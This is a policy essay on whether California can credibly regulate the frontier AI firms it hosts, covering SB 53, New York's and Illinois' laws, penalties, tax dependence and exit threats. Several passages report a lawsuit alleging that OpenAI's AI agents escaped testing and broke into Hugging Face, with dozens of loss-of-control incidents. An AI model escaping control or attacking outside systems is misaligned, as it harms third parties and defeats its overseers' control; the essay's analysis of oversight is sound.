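# Can a jurisdiction that hosts frontier AI firms regulate them credibly?

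## What it means to host an industry and to regulate it credibly

A host jurisdiction is a state or country where an industry's leading firms have their charters, head offices or staff, and which gains taxes, fees or jobs from them. In this sense, Delaware hosts much of American business, Nevada hosts casinos, and London, Zurich and New York host international finance. California is the leading host for artificial intelligence. *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (Brookings, 2024) counted 32 of Forbes' top 50 AI companies in the state, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. In 2025 California passed the first state safety law for developers of the most capable models, and New York followed. A host that regulates an industry both promotes and supervises it, so people elsewhere have reason to ask whether it will supervise seriously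 when doing so costs it money.

Most of the argument concerns frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote at the governor's request, defines these as the most capable foundation models. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system that takes a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can support many different applications. Under California's SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the legal archive AGORA), a foundation model is a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations, and the company that trains it is a frontier developer. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than three thousand years to reach that threshold, so the law covers only companies that can run many thousands of chips at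 once.

The government best placed to inspect frontier AI companies also has the most to lose by angering them. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that being home to so many of them gives California "both the capability and responsibility" to keep the technology safe. It also brings the state a great deal of tax revenue. In *The 2027-28 Budget*, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state legislature, found that income tax collections had grown at twice their historical rate for three fiscal years, largely because high earners pay state income tax on their investment gains and on the shares they receive as pay. The office forecast a deficit of $2 billion for 2027-28 if things go reasonably well, and annual deficits above $30 billion if the AI boom ends in a stock market crash. Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, put the deficit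 after such a crash at $35 billion a year by 2028-29.

Those are forecasts of a crash, and nobody at the office claimed that regulation would cause one. But a governor who reads them has a motive to avoid anything that might hurt AI share prices. In *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, the columnist Walters (2026) described politicians who want to get tougher on AI while relying on its stock proceeds to support the budget.

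In November 2026, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom called for state authority to order emergency shutdowns and to cap the use of AI to build its own successors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The same issue of their newsletter reported that Anthropic had gone public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. California would have a lot to lose from issuing a shutdown order against a company of that size.

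### Charter, headquarters and country

A company can have three hosts at once, and each of them has something different to lose.

The first kind of host is the state that grants a company's charter. That state's law creates the company and sets its directors' duties to shareholders and others, though the company may have no staff there. OpenAI is chartered in Delaware. Its main business is a public benefit corporation, so Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) names the defendant as OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names some benefit to the public, and whose directors must weigh that benefit against shareholders' profits. The charter state's law determines how much weight they must give it and who may complain if they give it none.

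Another kind of host is the state where the executives and engineers work, which for OpenAI is California. Its courts can reach the offices, people and documents. It also collects the staff's income tax, so it loses far more than a charter state if they leave.

Finally, at the national level, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the task as overseeing any system trained in the country and any system trained elsewhere by a company headquartered there. The paper suggests that governments could let companies amass large stocks of advanced chips only if those companies submit to oversight. A U.S. state would struggle to impose that condition. Brookings similarly points out that California can neither restrict chip exports nor change visa rules for foreign engineers.

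These distinctions hardly matter for a company with its charter, staff and country all in one place, such as a British firm in London, but they matter a good deal for OpenAI. Moving its charter from Delaware to Nevada would cost Delaware some fees without affecting California's tax base. Moving its engineers to Texas would hurt California but leave the United States as a whole no poorer. Which government should worry about a company's threat to leave therefore depends on what the company would move.

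None of this applies to a place that is only a market, where people use a company's products but the company has no charter, headquarters or large staff there. Such a place can still regulate the company. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that several California AI laws depend on where the user is and would bind a developer in Tokyo as much as one in San Francisco. One covers automated communication with people in California, and another covers AI systems that are publicly accessible there and have over a million monthly users. California was acting as a large market when it passed these laws, and any populous state could have done the same.

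Florida, for instance, is a market for OpenAI. On June 1, 2026, its attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) presents the case as the first brought by any state. A state attorney general is the state's chief law officer and can sue companies in the state's name. The complaint describes a power to enforce consumer protection law and the common law "in the public interest", so the office need not wait for an injured customer to hire a lawyer. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53. Voters there elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so the person who decides whether to sue is not the person who has to balance the budget.

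Florida's moving first is only weak evidence that a jurisdiction with little to lose finds it easier to be strict. Its complaint is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on users, which Florida can see as easily as California can. A jurisdiction that is only a market has much less control over what a developer does before it sells anything. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that a single jurisdiction's rules bind foreign providers only when they sell into its territory or operate there, and a developer can decline to sell. Brookings gave the example of Anthropic, which in 2024 was limiting its business in the European Union. A company that withdraws from a market loses customers, but to escape the jurisdiction that hosts its headquarters, it has to move its staff.

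### Whom the rules must convince

Regulation is credible, in the sense that matters most here, when outsiders have good reason to expect the host to enforce it against its largest firms even when doing so harms the host's own interests. Outsiders are those who bear the risks but have no vote in the host jurisdiction and no share in its revenue, such as a hospital in another state or a foreign government. People within the jurisdiction can also doubt its enforcement. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general to reopen the agreement under which OpenAI had restructured as a for-profit business. They complained that the agreement did too little to protect the company's charitable mission (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

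Economists who write about regulatory credibility have usually meant credibility to the firms being regulated. Their standard case is a telephone company. Before the company lays its cables, the government promises fair prices and a stable license. Once the cables are in the ground, the company cannot take them away, and the government can win votes by forcing prices down. A company that foresees this will invest less, or not at all, and the public ends up with poor telephone service. To prevent this, the government needs a credible commitment, a promise that people believe because breaking it would harm whoever made it.

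*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared telecommunications regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. It found that different regulatory procedures could work well, provided something in the political system restrained "arbitrary administrative action". One common restraint is a regulator independent of ministers. Europe had only a few such agencies in the early 1980s, but by the end of the century they had spread across countries and sectors. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (Gilardi, 2005) attributes their spread partly to governments that were privatizing utilities and wanted investors to believe their commitments.

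AI developers have the same interest in stable rules. Hashim and colleagues call the current federal executive "capricious" and recall that it targeted Anthropic earlier in 2026. A company that expects such treatment may well obey the government, but it cannot plan around the government's decisions.

A host can satisfy its firms and still fail everyone else. In an invented case, a small country has one large manufacturer, which makes heart valves and pays a fifth of all taxes. Parliament passes a strict safety code, promises not to amend it for fifteen years, and gives the company a right of appeal to an independent court. Over those years, inspectors find defective valves six times, and each time they send the company a letter instead of imposing a fine. The company has good reason to trust the rules and builds a second factory, but a surgeon abroad who knows about the six letters has no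 reason to trust them.

A government that has promised a company not to change its rules suddenly will also find it hard to tighten a rule that has failed. An independent enforcer can help, because an official who is free of the finance ministry has less reason to take too much money from a company or to go easy on it to protect the budget. A telephone company cannot move its network abroad, so the older literature dealt mostly with governments that take too much. An AI developer's main assets are its staff and its trained models, which are probably easier to move, so with AI there is more reason to worry about governments that ask too little.

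### Four tests of a host's record

Every host says that it is firm. A few days before he signed SB 53, Newsom said, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry," in remarks that appear in Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025). A governor who had submitted would have said the same, so the statement is no help in telling one kind from the other. Conduct is a better guide, above all in situations where a timid host would be likely to hold back. There are four of these that an observer can check from public records:

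1. **Largest firm.** Has the host acted against its biggest company in the industry, or only against small ones?
2. **Exit threat.** Has it acted, or kept a rule in place, after a firm said or hinted that it would move?
3. **Downturn.** Has it enforced its rules while its own revenue was falling?
4. **Victims elsewhere.** Has it acted when most of the people harmed lived outside its borders and could not vote there?

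Hard cases count for more because strict and timid hosts differ more in how they handle them. Suppose a strict host would sue its largest firm in 60 of every 100 cases that deserved it, and a timid host in 10. An observer who starts with even odds that a host is strict should move to six to one in favor after seeing such a suit. Now suppose strict hosts fine small offenders in 90 of 100 deserving cases and timid hosts in 80. Seeing such a fine should move the observer only from even odds to nine to eight. The numbers are made up, but the gap between the two results does not depend on their being exact.

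The arithmetic also shows how a test can become less informative. Walters cites an NBC poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their 2026 vote for Congress. When voters are that concerned, even a timid host may sue a large AI company because suing is popular, so the suit is weaker evidence of what the host would do once attention had moved on. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reports a suit of November 16, 2026 that bears on the first test, though its value as evidence may be limited for this reason. California has almost no record with AI developers on the third test, since the boom that fills its treasury had only begun to slow when the Legislative Analyst's Office published its forecast that same week.

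The size of a penalty matters as well as whether the host imposes it. The penalty section of SB 53, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), allows at most $1 million per violation. The companies it covers have annual revenues above $500 million, so even for the smallest of them, one maximum penalty would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A host could enforce that section against every large developer it has without doing anything very costly.

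### Three arguments about hosts

The dispute over whether a host can pass such tests comes down mostly to three arguments.

The capture argument is that a dominant industry will bend its host's rules to its own advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI especially prone to this because the technology changes fast, the companies know more than their regulators, and a few of them hold most of the resources. The competition argument is that a host must match the looser rules of its rivals or lose its firms. Companies can encourage this fear. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects pleas in which American developers cite rivalry with China to ask for lighter regulation. The knowledge argument supports regulation by the host, on the grounds that only the host, with the engineers and laboratories close at hand, can learn enough about the technology to regulate it well.

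However, a government that hosts AI firms does not necessarily know what they are building. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, governments until recently learned of new cutting-edge models only when a company announced them or chose to notify the government, and this was true even of the United States, which hosted most of the leading developers.

A single event can often support all three arguments. As SB 53 moved through the legislature in 2025, its sponsors dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The industry may have got its way, the state may have feared losing companies to Texas, or legislators may have learned from people who understood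 the technology that parts of the bill would not work. The amendments alone cannot show which explanation is right. Enforcement can be better evidence, because a host that is captured or fears exit would hold back in the four situations above, while a host that benefits from its knowledge of the industry would find faults that Florida or Brussels would have missed.

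## Which legal powers come with being the host

A government's legal power to enforce rules on a company depends on which part of the company it hosts. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) names California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions most able to bind frontier developers. The locations of five leading developers, listed in the table below as of early 2026, help explain why. The table includes only the best-known computing sites because companies often add new ones.

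| Developer | Place of incorporation | Headquarters | Best-known computing sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | San Francisco, California | Abilene, Texas |
| Anthropic | Delaware | San Francisco, California | New Carlisle, Indiana |
| Google DeepMind | England and Wales (parent Alphabet: Delaware) | London (Alphabet: Mountain View, California) | Google data centers in Iowa, Nebraska, Ohio and elsewhere |
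| Meta | Delaware | Menlo Park, California | New Albany, Ohio; Richland Parish, Louisiana |
| xAI | Nevada (parent SpaceX: Texas) | Palo Alto, California (SpaceX: Starbase, Texas) | Memphis, Tennessee; Southaven, Mississippi |

Delaware chartered most of these companies and California has most of their head offices, but the largest known AI data centers are in neither state. A state that has only the data centers can use its rules on land, power and air quality. In 2025, for example, county health officials in Memphis gave xAI a permit for gas turbines at its data center. Requiring such permits lets officials delay construction but gives them little say over what the company trains there.

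### Charter, office and market

Courts throughout the United States apply the charter state's law to disputes among a company, its directors and its shareholders, wherever the company operates. People injured by a model cannot sue under this law. Under Delaware law, only shareholders could sue OpenAI's directors for neglecting its public benefit, and they would together need to own at least 2% of the shares. If the company were listed on a stock exchange, they would need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

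A charter or a head office also gives a state's courts general jurisdiction, the power to hear any claim against a company, including claims about its conduct elsewhere. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court limited this power, in nearly all cases, to places where a company has its charter or principal place of business. Argentine residents had sued the German carmaker in California over abuses that its Argentine subsidiary had allegedly helped commit during the country's military dictatorship. The Court ruled that car sales in California were not enough to give courts there general jurisdiction over Daimler.

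OpenAI is at home in California, so a Norwegian hospital harmed by one of its models could sue it in San Francisco without showing that anything happened in the state, though a judge might send the case to a more convenient court. The same suit would probably fail in Florida, because where a company only has customers, courts can generally hear only claims connected with what it did or sold there. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT's effects on its residents fits within that limit, but a suit over a failed experiment in San Francisco that hurt nobody in Florida probably would not. Outsiders can therefore sue in the host's courts even when its officials would rather not act. SpaceX is an exception among the parent companies in the table. It is not at home in California because its charter and head office are both in Texas.

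The headquarters state can also obtain testimony and documents more easily than other states can. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an investigative subpoena that Attorney General Rob Bonta sent to OpenAI in September 2026. He was investigating a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He sued in November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. Florida can subpoena OpenAI too, but it would generally need a California court's help to make an engineer in San Francisco testify.

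California's employment law also covers employees who work in the state. The state does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer who resigns over safety can join a rival immediately. California also supervises charities with assets in the state, which gave it a say in how OpenAI became a for-profit business.

A state where AI firms have customers but no operations can set conditions of sale, such as requiring a safety report before a company offers a model there. Its last resort is to ban the model, which also denies it to the state's own residents.

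### What the state laws require

SB 53, in force since January 2026, works mostly by making companies write down what they will do and then holding them to it. Under the text in AGORA, a developer above the law's revenue threshold must publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, protects its models from theft and controls the dangers of using them inside the company. The law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. By the time it releases a new frontier model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how it assessed catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

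Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but few events qualify. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in "unprecedented", according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according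 to the complaint, and Hugging Face found that five customer datasets had been accessed. Even so, the break-in may not qualify, because nothing in those accounts suggests an injury or a billion dollars of damage.

One remaining clause of SB 53 might have required a report. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. But the clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behavior, and these agents were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation. A lawyer could answer that the evaluation was supposed to test hacking, not deception of OpenAI. If a reporting law leaves this case open to argument, outsiders could fail to learn a good deal that they would want to know.

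The whistleblower provisions are stronger. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents and who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before they passed the bill, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

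The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses nearly the same definitions as SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts once the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Like SB 53, it requires summaries of internal-use risk every three months. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the agreement of the state's new oversight office, whereas in California it can choose any reasonable schedule itself. Large developers must also file an ownership statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to do so. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's office can also write further rules as needed, while SB 53 gives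 California's agency no such broad power.

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The comparison below uses the two statutes and, for Illinois, DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
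|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Largest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

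Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending in June 2026, when the think tank CSIS finished the comparison in its *Toward a Federal Framework*. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* still named only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted such laws.

Audit rules in three states are too little evidence to show whether hosting AI developers makes a state more timid about regulating them. Only Illinois, which hosts none of the five developers in the first table, requires independent audits. California, which does host developers, considered requiring audits and dropped the idea. But New York also hosts none of the five, and its legislators gave up an audit requirement too, after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition".

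Most of these duties do not depend on hosting. SB 53 has no clause that limits it to companies located in California. New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in the state, so having either an office or a customer there is enough. A company that only sells into these states may still have to publish a framework, report incidents and pay penalties. Whistleblower protection does depend on hosting, because a state's employment law normally protects people who work in that state. A safety engineer in San Francisco can rely on SB 53, but one in DeepMind's London office would probably struggle to. Hosting therefore matters most for detecting hidden violations, which are most likely to come to light through an employee.

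### What the largest fine would cost a developer

Suppose a developer breaks SB 53 once, and the state has a 10% chance of finding out and winning in court. The largest fine is $1 million, so the expected fine is $100,000. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualized revenue for 2025 above $20 billion, and it has very probably grown since. At $20 billion a year, a company takes in $100,000 in less than three minutes. At the same odds, the expected fine for a repeat violation in New York would be $300,000, or about eight minutes of revenue.

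Deterrence depends on how the expected fine compares with the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose that skipping a required safety step lets the company release a model one day early, and that the early release adds 1% to that day's revenue of about $55 million. The company gains $550,000, more than five times California's expected fine. If the state were certain to catch the violation, the $1 million fine would exceed the gain from releasing one day early, but not the $1.1 million gain from releasing two days early. The real deterrent is larger, because the state could claim several violations and a lawsuit brings legal costs and bad publicity. But better detection alone cannot make up for such a low maximum fine.

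General consumer law can cost a company more than SB 53. Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation of California's Unfair Competition Law by each defendant, according to Xinhua. There is no overall limit, and 400 violations would match SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, Boone reports, and either order could hurt the company more than a fine. Most states have similar consumer laws, so this power does not come from being the host.

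### The constitutional limit on rules that reach other states

The U.S. Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that, even where Congress has passed no law, a state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. This limit is called the dormant commerce clause, and companies can use it to challenge state AI laws.

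The leading case on state laws that affect conduct elsewhere is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Californians get nearly all their pork from other states, so producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms there. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their challenge, holding that a law that treats local and outside sellers alike is not invalid merely because it has large practical effects beyond the state. However, a majority of the justices accepted that courts can still strike down such a law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

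*A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* argues that this decision does not protect state rules on AI development. Frazier writes that a farmer can keep pigs for the California market in separate pens, but training a second version of a frontier model is a billion-dollar undertaking. Developers would therefore train one model to satisfy the strictest state and sell it everywhere. People in other states would be subject to the resulting delays and changes without having had a vote. Frazier would leave the development of frontier models to Congress and let states regulate how people use them locally.

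His objection is strongest against a law that dictates how to train a model, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does that. A company can publish a framework or report an incident without a second training run. The objection would apply much more strongly to an order to stop training or to build in a particular safeguard.

California, unlike Illinois, can also argue that its rules govern work done in the state, such as when staff in San Francisco decide whether a model has passed its safety tests. A state may ordinarily regulate work within its borders even if the product is sold elsewhere, as it does with safety in chemical plants. A law that burdens the host's own industry is also unlikely to be protectionist. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on plastic milk containers and treated the harm to major in-state businesses as a safeguard against abuse,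 since those businesses could oppose the law in their own state.

The objection still has some force. An engineer in San Francisco may be running a training job on chips in Texas, so a rule about the job itself would govern conduct in two states. Under the balancing test, courts also weigh the burden on interstate trade, no matter where the regulated work takes place. A duty to report accidents at a San Francisco office would very likely survive that test, but a shutdown order against a company with customers in all fifty states might not.

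Frazier's complaint about voting applies to lax rules as well as strict ones. People in Ohio have no vote on a California law, whether it delays a useful model or allows the release of a dangerous one. His remedy for both would be legislation by Congress, which can override state law.

### How far California's rules travel

A law that covers only California can change what companies do elsewhere, because making one version of a product is often cheaper than making two. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in 1995. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the state's warning labels for chemicals that cause cancer, which people all over the country have seen. Labeling everything can be simpler for a manufacturer than labeling only the goods bound for California.

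Josephson took five conditions for such an effect from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's work on the European Union. The market must be large, the government must be able to enforce its rules, and it must want strict ones. Companies must also be unable to escape by moving the regulated thing elsewhere, or to split it cheaply into a compliant and a non-compliant version. He then estimated how likely three sorts of California AI rule would be to bind companies beyond the state:

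- **Rules on training data that includes Californians' personal information:** about 80%. Developers cannot tell which parts of an internet-sized dataset came from Californians, and retraining a model for other markets is expensive.
- **Safety requirements for models trained with more than a set amount of computing:** about 20%. He saw little public will for them, and thought a developer could save an earlier, less-trained copy of a model for California.
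- **Rules based on risk, like those the European Union was then proposing:** about 80%.

SB 53 uses a computing threshold, so it resembles the rule Josephson thought least likely to spread. Both of his reasons for doubt now look weaker. The legislature passed the law, and a developer could not escape it by selling Californians a less-trained copy, because any large company that has trained a frontier model must publish a framework. People everywhere can read the framework once it is online. But Josephson was considering a rule that would require safety features, and SB 53 mostly requires documents. People in other states therefore get more information about the models, though not necessarily safer models.

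In *Governing Frontier AI*, Tran (2025) expected SB 53 to influence companies nationwide because most frontier developers are headquartered in California and do a lot of business there. Other legislatures have also copied the law. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls New York's quick alignment with SB 53 an example of the "Sacramento Effect". DWT considers the laws of California, New York and Illinois together a national standard in practice.

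Josephson thought that California's AI rules would matter even if no other state or out-of-state company followed them, because so much AI work happens in Silicon Valley. He had once compared such rules to Iowa regulating new corn technology or West Virginia limiting coal, but later conceded that the comparison was flawed because corn and coal matter more to those states than AI does to California. He was writing while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, before AI shares had contributed so much to California's budget.

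## How much the host depends on the industry, and whether AI developers can leave

Delaware and Nevada are better comparisons for California and its AI industry than Iowa and its corn or West Virginia and its coal, which Josephson conceded were poor ones. Delaware and Nevada each earn a large part of their budget from an industry that they also regulate. The relevant measure is dependence, meaning the share of its public revenue and employment that a host would lose if the industry shrank or left. Revenue is easier to measure than employment. The table below shows the money that comes most directly from each state's industry as a share of revenue in the General Fund, which pays for most public services.

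| Host | What the state taxes | Yearly revenue | Share of General Fund revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Company charters | About $2.1 billion | About 30% |
| Nevada | Casinos' winnings from gamblers | About $1 billion | About 17% |
| California | Stock pay at ten large technology companies | About $14 billion | About 6% |

The Delaware revenue is an estimate for fiscal year 2026 by the state's official forecasters, DEFAC (2026). It includes filing fees and yearly taxes on corporations, partnerships and limited liability companies. The state's General Fund is projected to take in about $6.9 billion (NASBO, *Delaware Budget*). Nevada taxes most casino winnings at 6.75%. Its casinos won about $15.6 billion in 2024, and its General Fund takes in roughly $6 billion a year. Tourists also bring in sales, payroll and hotel taxes, so Nevada's dependence is a good deal higher than the 17% that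 comes from the casino tax.

California's $14 billion is income tax on the company shares that technology workers receive on top of their salaries. Employers must withhold tax on the shares' value when employees gain ownership of them, as they do with wages. The Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO)'s *California Economy and Taxes* (2026), a running series of posts, attributes about 13% of all the income tax that employers withhold to stock pay at ten large companies. A year earlier, the LAO had estimated about 10% for the state's technology companies. Three years before that, the share was more than 6%, according to CalMatters (2026). The table's 6% is based on a rough General Fund total, which adds some $35 billion of sales tax to the $198 billion of income and corporation tax that the LAO's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) forecast for 2025-26.

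By this measure, California depends on its technology companies about a fifth as much as Delaware depends on charters. But 6% is too high for frontier developers alone. Of the state's five largest technology companies, only Google and Meta are leading frontier developers. The others are Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom. The count did not yet include Anthropic, because it had only just gone public.

As a measure of dependence on the AI boom, 6% is too low, because it leaves out ordinary salaries and investors' capital gains. The budget forecasts of November 2026 give a broader measure. Yu reports that the deficit reaches $15 billion a year by 2028-29 in the main forecast, and would be $20 billion larger after a stock market crash. That $20 billion is nearly 9% of the General Fund, and it may still be an underestimate, because the main forecast already allows for some weakness in the market. The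 Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) warned in March that past major downturns have cut revenue by 30% for three years. In November, it advised legislators to put any further windfall into reserves or debt repayment. Larger reserves would also give the state less to fear from annoying its biggest taxpayers.

### Which revenue leaves with a company

A Delaware company can become a Texas company, and stop paying Delaware's charter fees, without moving its offices. It needs the approval of its board and shareholders, and then it makes a filing. But no single company pays Delaware much. The yearly tax is capped at $250,000 even for the largest companies, according to WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer touts incorporation growth, but hasn't released tax revenue data*. Delaware would have to lose about 83 companies paying that maximum to lose 1% of its charter revenue. The danger for Delaware is that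 many companies leave together, and several well-known ones, including Tesla and SpaceX, have already left.

California's revenue is harder to move but much more concentrated. Tax on stock pay averages $1.4 billion a year for each of the ten technology companies, so losing one would noticeably reduce the state's revenue. However, California collects this tax for as long as the employees stay, so it would lose almost nothing if a company moved its head office to Austin and kept its engineers in San Francisco. Engineers who moved would still owe California tax on the part of each share award they had earned while working there.

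Corporation tax depends even less on where a company is. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) explains that California taxes a company's profits according to its sales to customers in the state. If a carmaker makes a fifth of its American sales in California, the state taxes a fifth of its American profits, even if the owner lives in Texas. Nevada's casino tax is probably the safest, because a casino on the Las Vegas Strip cannot move to Utah.

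A stock market listing brings in mostly one-time tax revenue. The Legislative Analyst estimates that Anthropic's listing added about $1 billion to the tax that California employers withheld in November 2026. Meta's 2012 listing brought the state about $1.3 billion at a valuation of roughly $104 billion, according to RTTNews' *California poised for tax windfall from SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs* (2026). Anthropic was worth more than twelve times as much. The two amounts may not cover the same taxes or period, but Stanciuc (2026), in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs*, also gives reasons why a listing now yields less. Companies have changed how they pay their staff, so many employees come to own their shares over several years before the listing and owe the tax as they go. Some sell shares early in sales that the company arranges, and the very rich can borrow against their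 shares without selling them.

### Four kinds of exit

A company that threatens to leave could mean any of four things. The table shows what a frontier developer would lose by doing each, and how it would affect California's power over the company.

| What moves | Cost to the developer | Effect on California's powers |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Small: legal fees and a shareholder vote | None if the charter was in Delaware |
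| Headquarters | Moderate: new offices, and executives who must relocate | Its courts can no longer hear every kind of claim against the company, but its rules for work done and products sold in the state still apply |
| Research staff | Very large: months of disruption, and resignations | It loses income tax, employment law protection for whistleblowers and easy access to witnesses |
| Computing | Small for the next data center, large for an existing one | Very little, since the largest known sites are already in other states |

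The moves a company can make cheaply do California little financial harm. Moving its researchers would do a lot of harm, but it would also be risky for the company. Because California rarely enforces non-compete agreements, a researcher who doesn't want to live in Texas can take a job at a nearby rival. A developer that required its researchers to move might lose some of its best within weeks.

A company can also leave gradually, by keeping its current staff where they are and opening its next laboratory in another state, which adds almost nothing to its costs. California would keep its existing revenue and miss only what the new laboratory would have brought in, and nobody could be sure that its rules were the reason. A host should probably take this kind of exit the most seriously, and it is the hardest to measure.

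### When leaving pays

A simple model describes the company's choice. The company leaves when

C > V + M/T

where C is the yearly cost of the rules that it would escape by moving, and V is how much more its present location is worth to it each year than the best alternative. M is the one-time cost of moving, which the company spreads over T years.

A hypothetical company with 2,000 researchers in San Francisco believes that hiring would be slower in any other city and that this would cost it $300 million a year, so V is $300 million. Moving would cost $1 billion, or $100 million a year over ten years. The company should therefore stay unless moving would free it from rules that cost more than $400 million a year. A safety law that cost it $60 million a year would be far too small an expense to justify moving.

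Suppose instead that the state passes a law that costs the company $500 million a year, and that $350 million of this comes from duties that apply to anyone who sells AI models in California. The company would still have to pay that $350 million if it moved to Texas. Moving would save it only $150 million a year, so it should stay. Most of the duties in SB 53 are of this kind, so a company that left California because of the law would escape little apart from the whistleblower protections.

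The same formula explains why companies move their charters more often than their laboratories. If a Delaware charter is worth $1 million a year more to a company than a Nevada one, and switching costs $5 million spread over ten years, a legal change that costs the company $2 million a year is enough to make it leave. These numbers are also invented, but V and M are certainly far smaller for a charter than for a research staff.

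A weakness of the model is that it treats the decision whether to move as a calculation by the company, when a founder who controls the company may also move it out of anger or to lower a personal tax bill.

### Threats and moves before 2026

The best-known exit threat by an AI developer was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Developers that spent more than $100 million training a model would have had to adopt a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. That August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices. Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, so moving out of the state would not exempt a company.

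On the model's terms, Wiener was right, because moving would have saved the company very little and so a threat to leave should not have worried anyone much. But Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September. His veto message gave other reasons, chiefly that the bill covered AI models based on their size, regardless of how people would use them. He had also warned publicly that it might have a chilling effect on the industry, so fear of losing companies may well have played some part.

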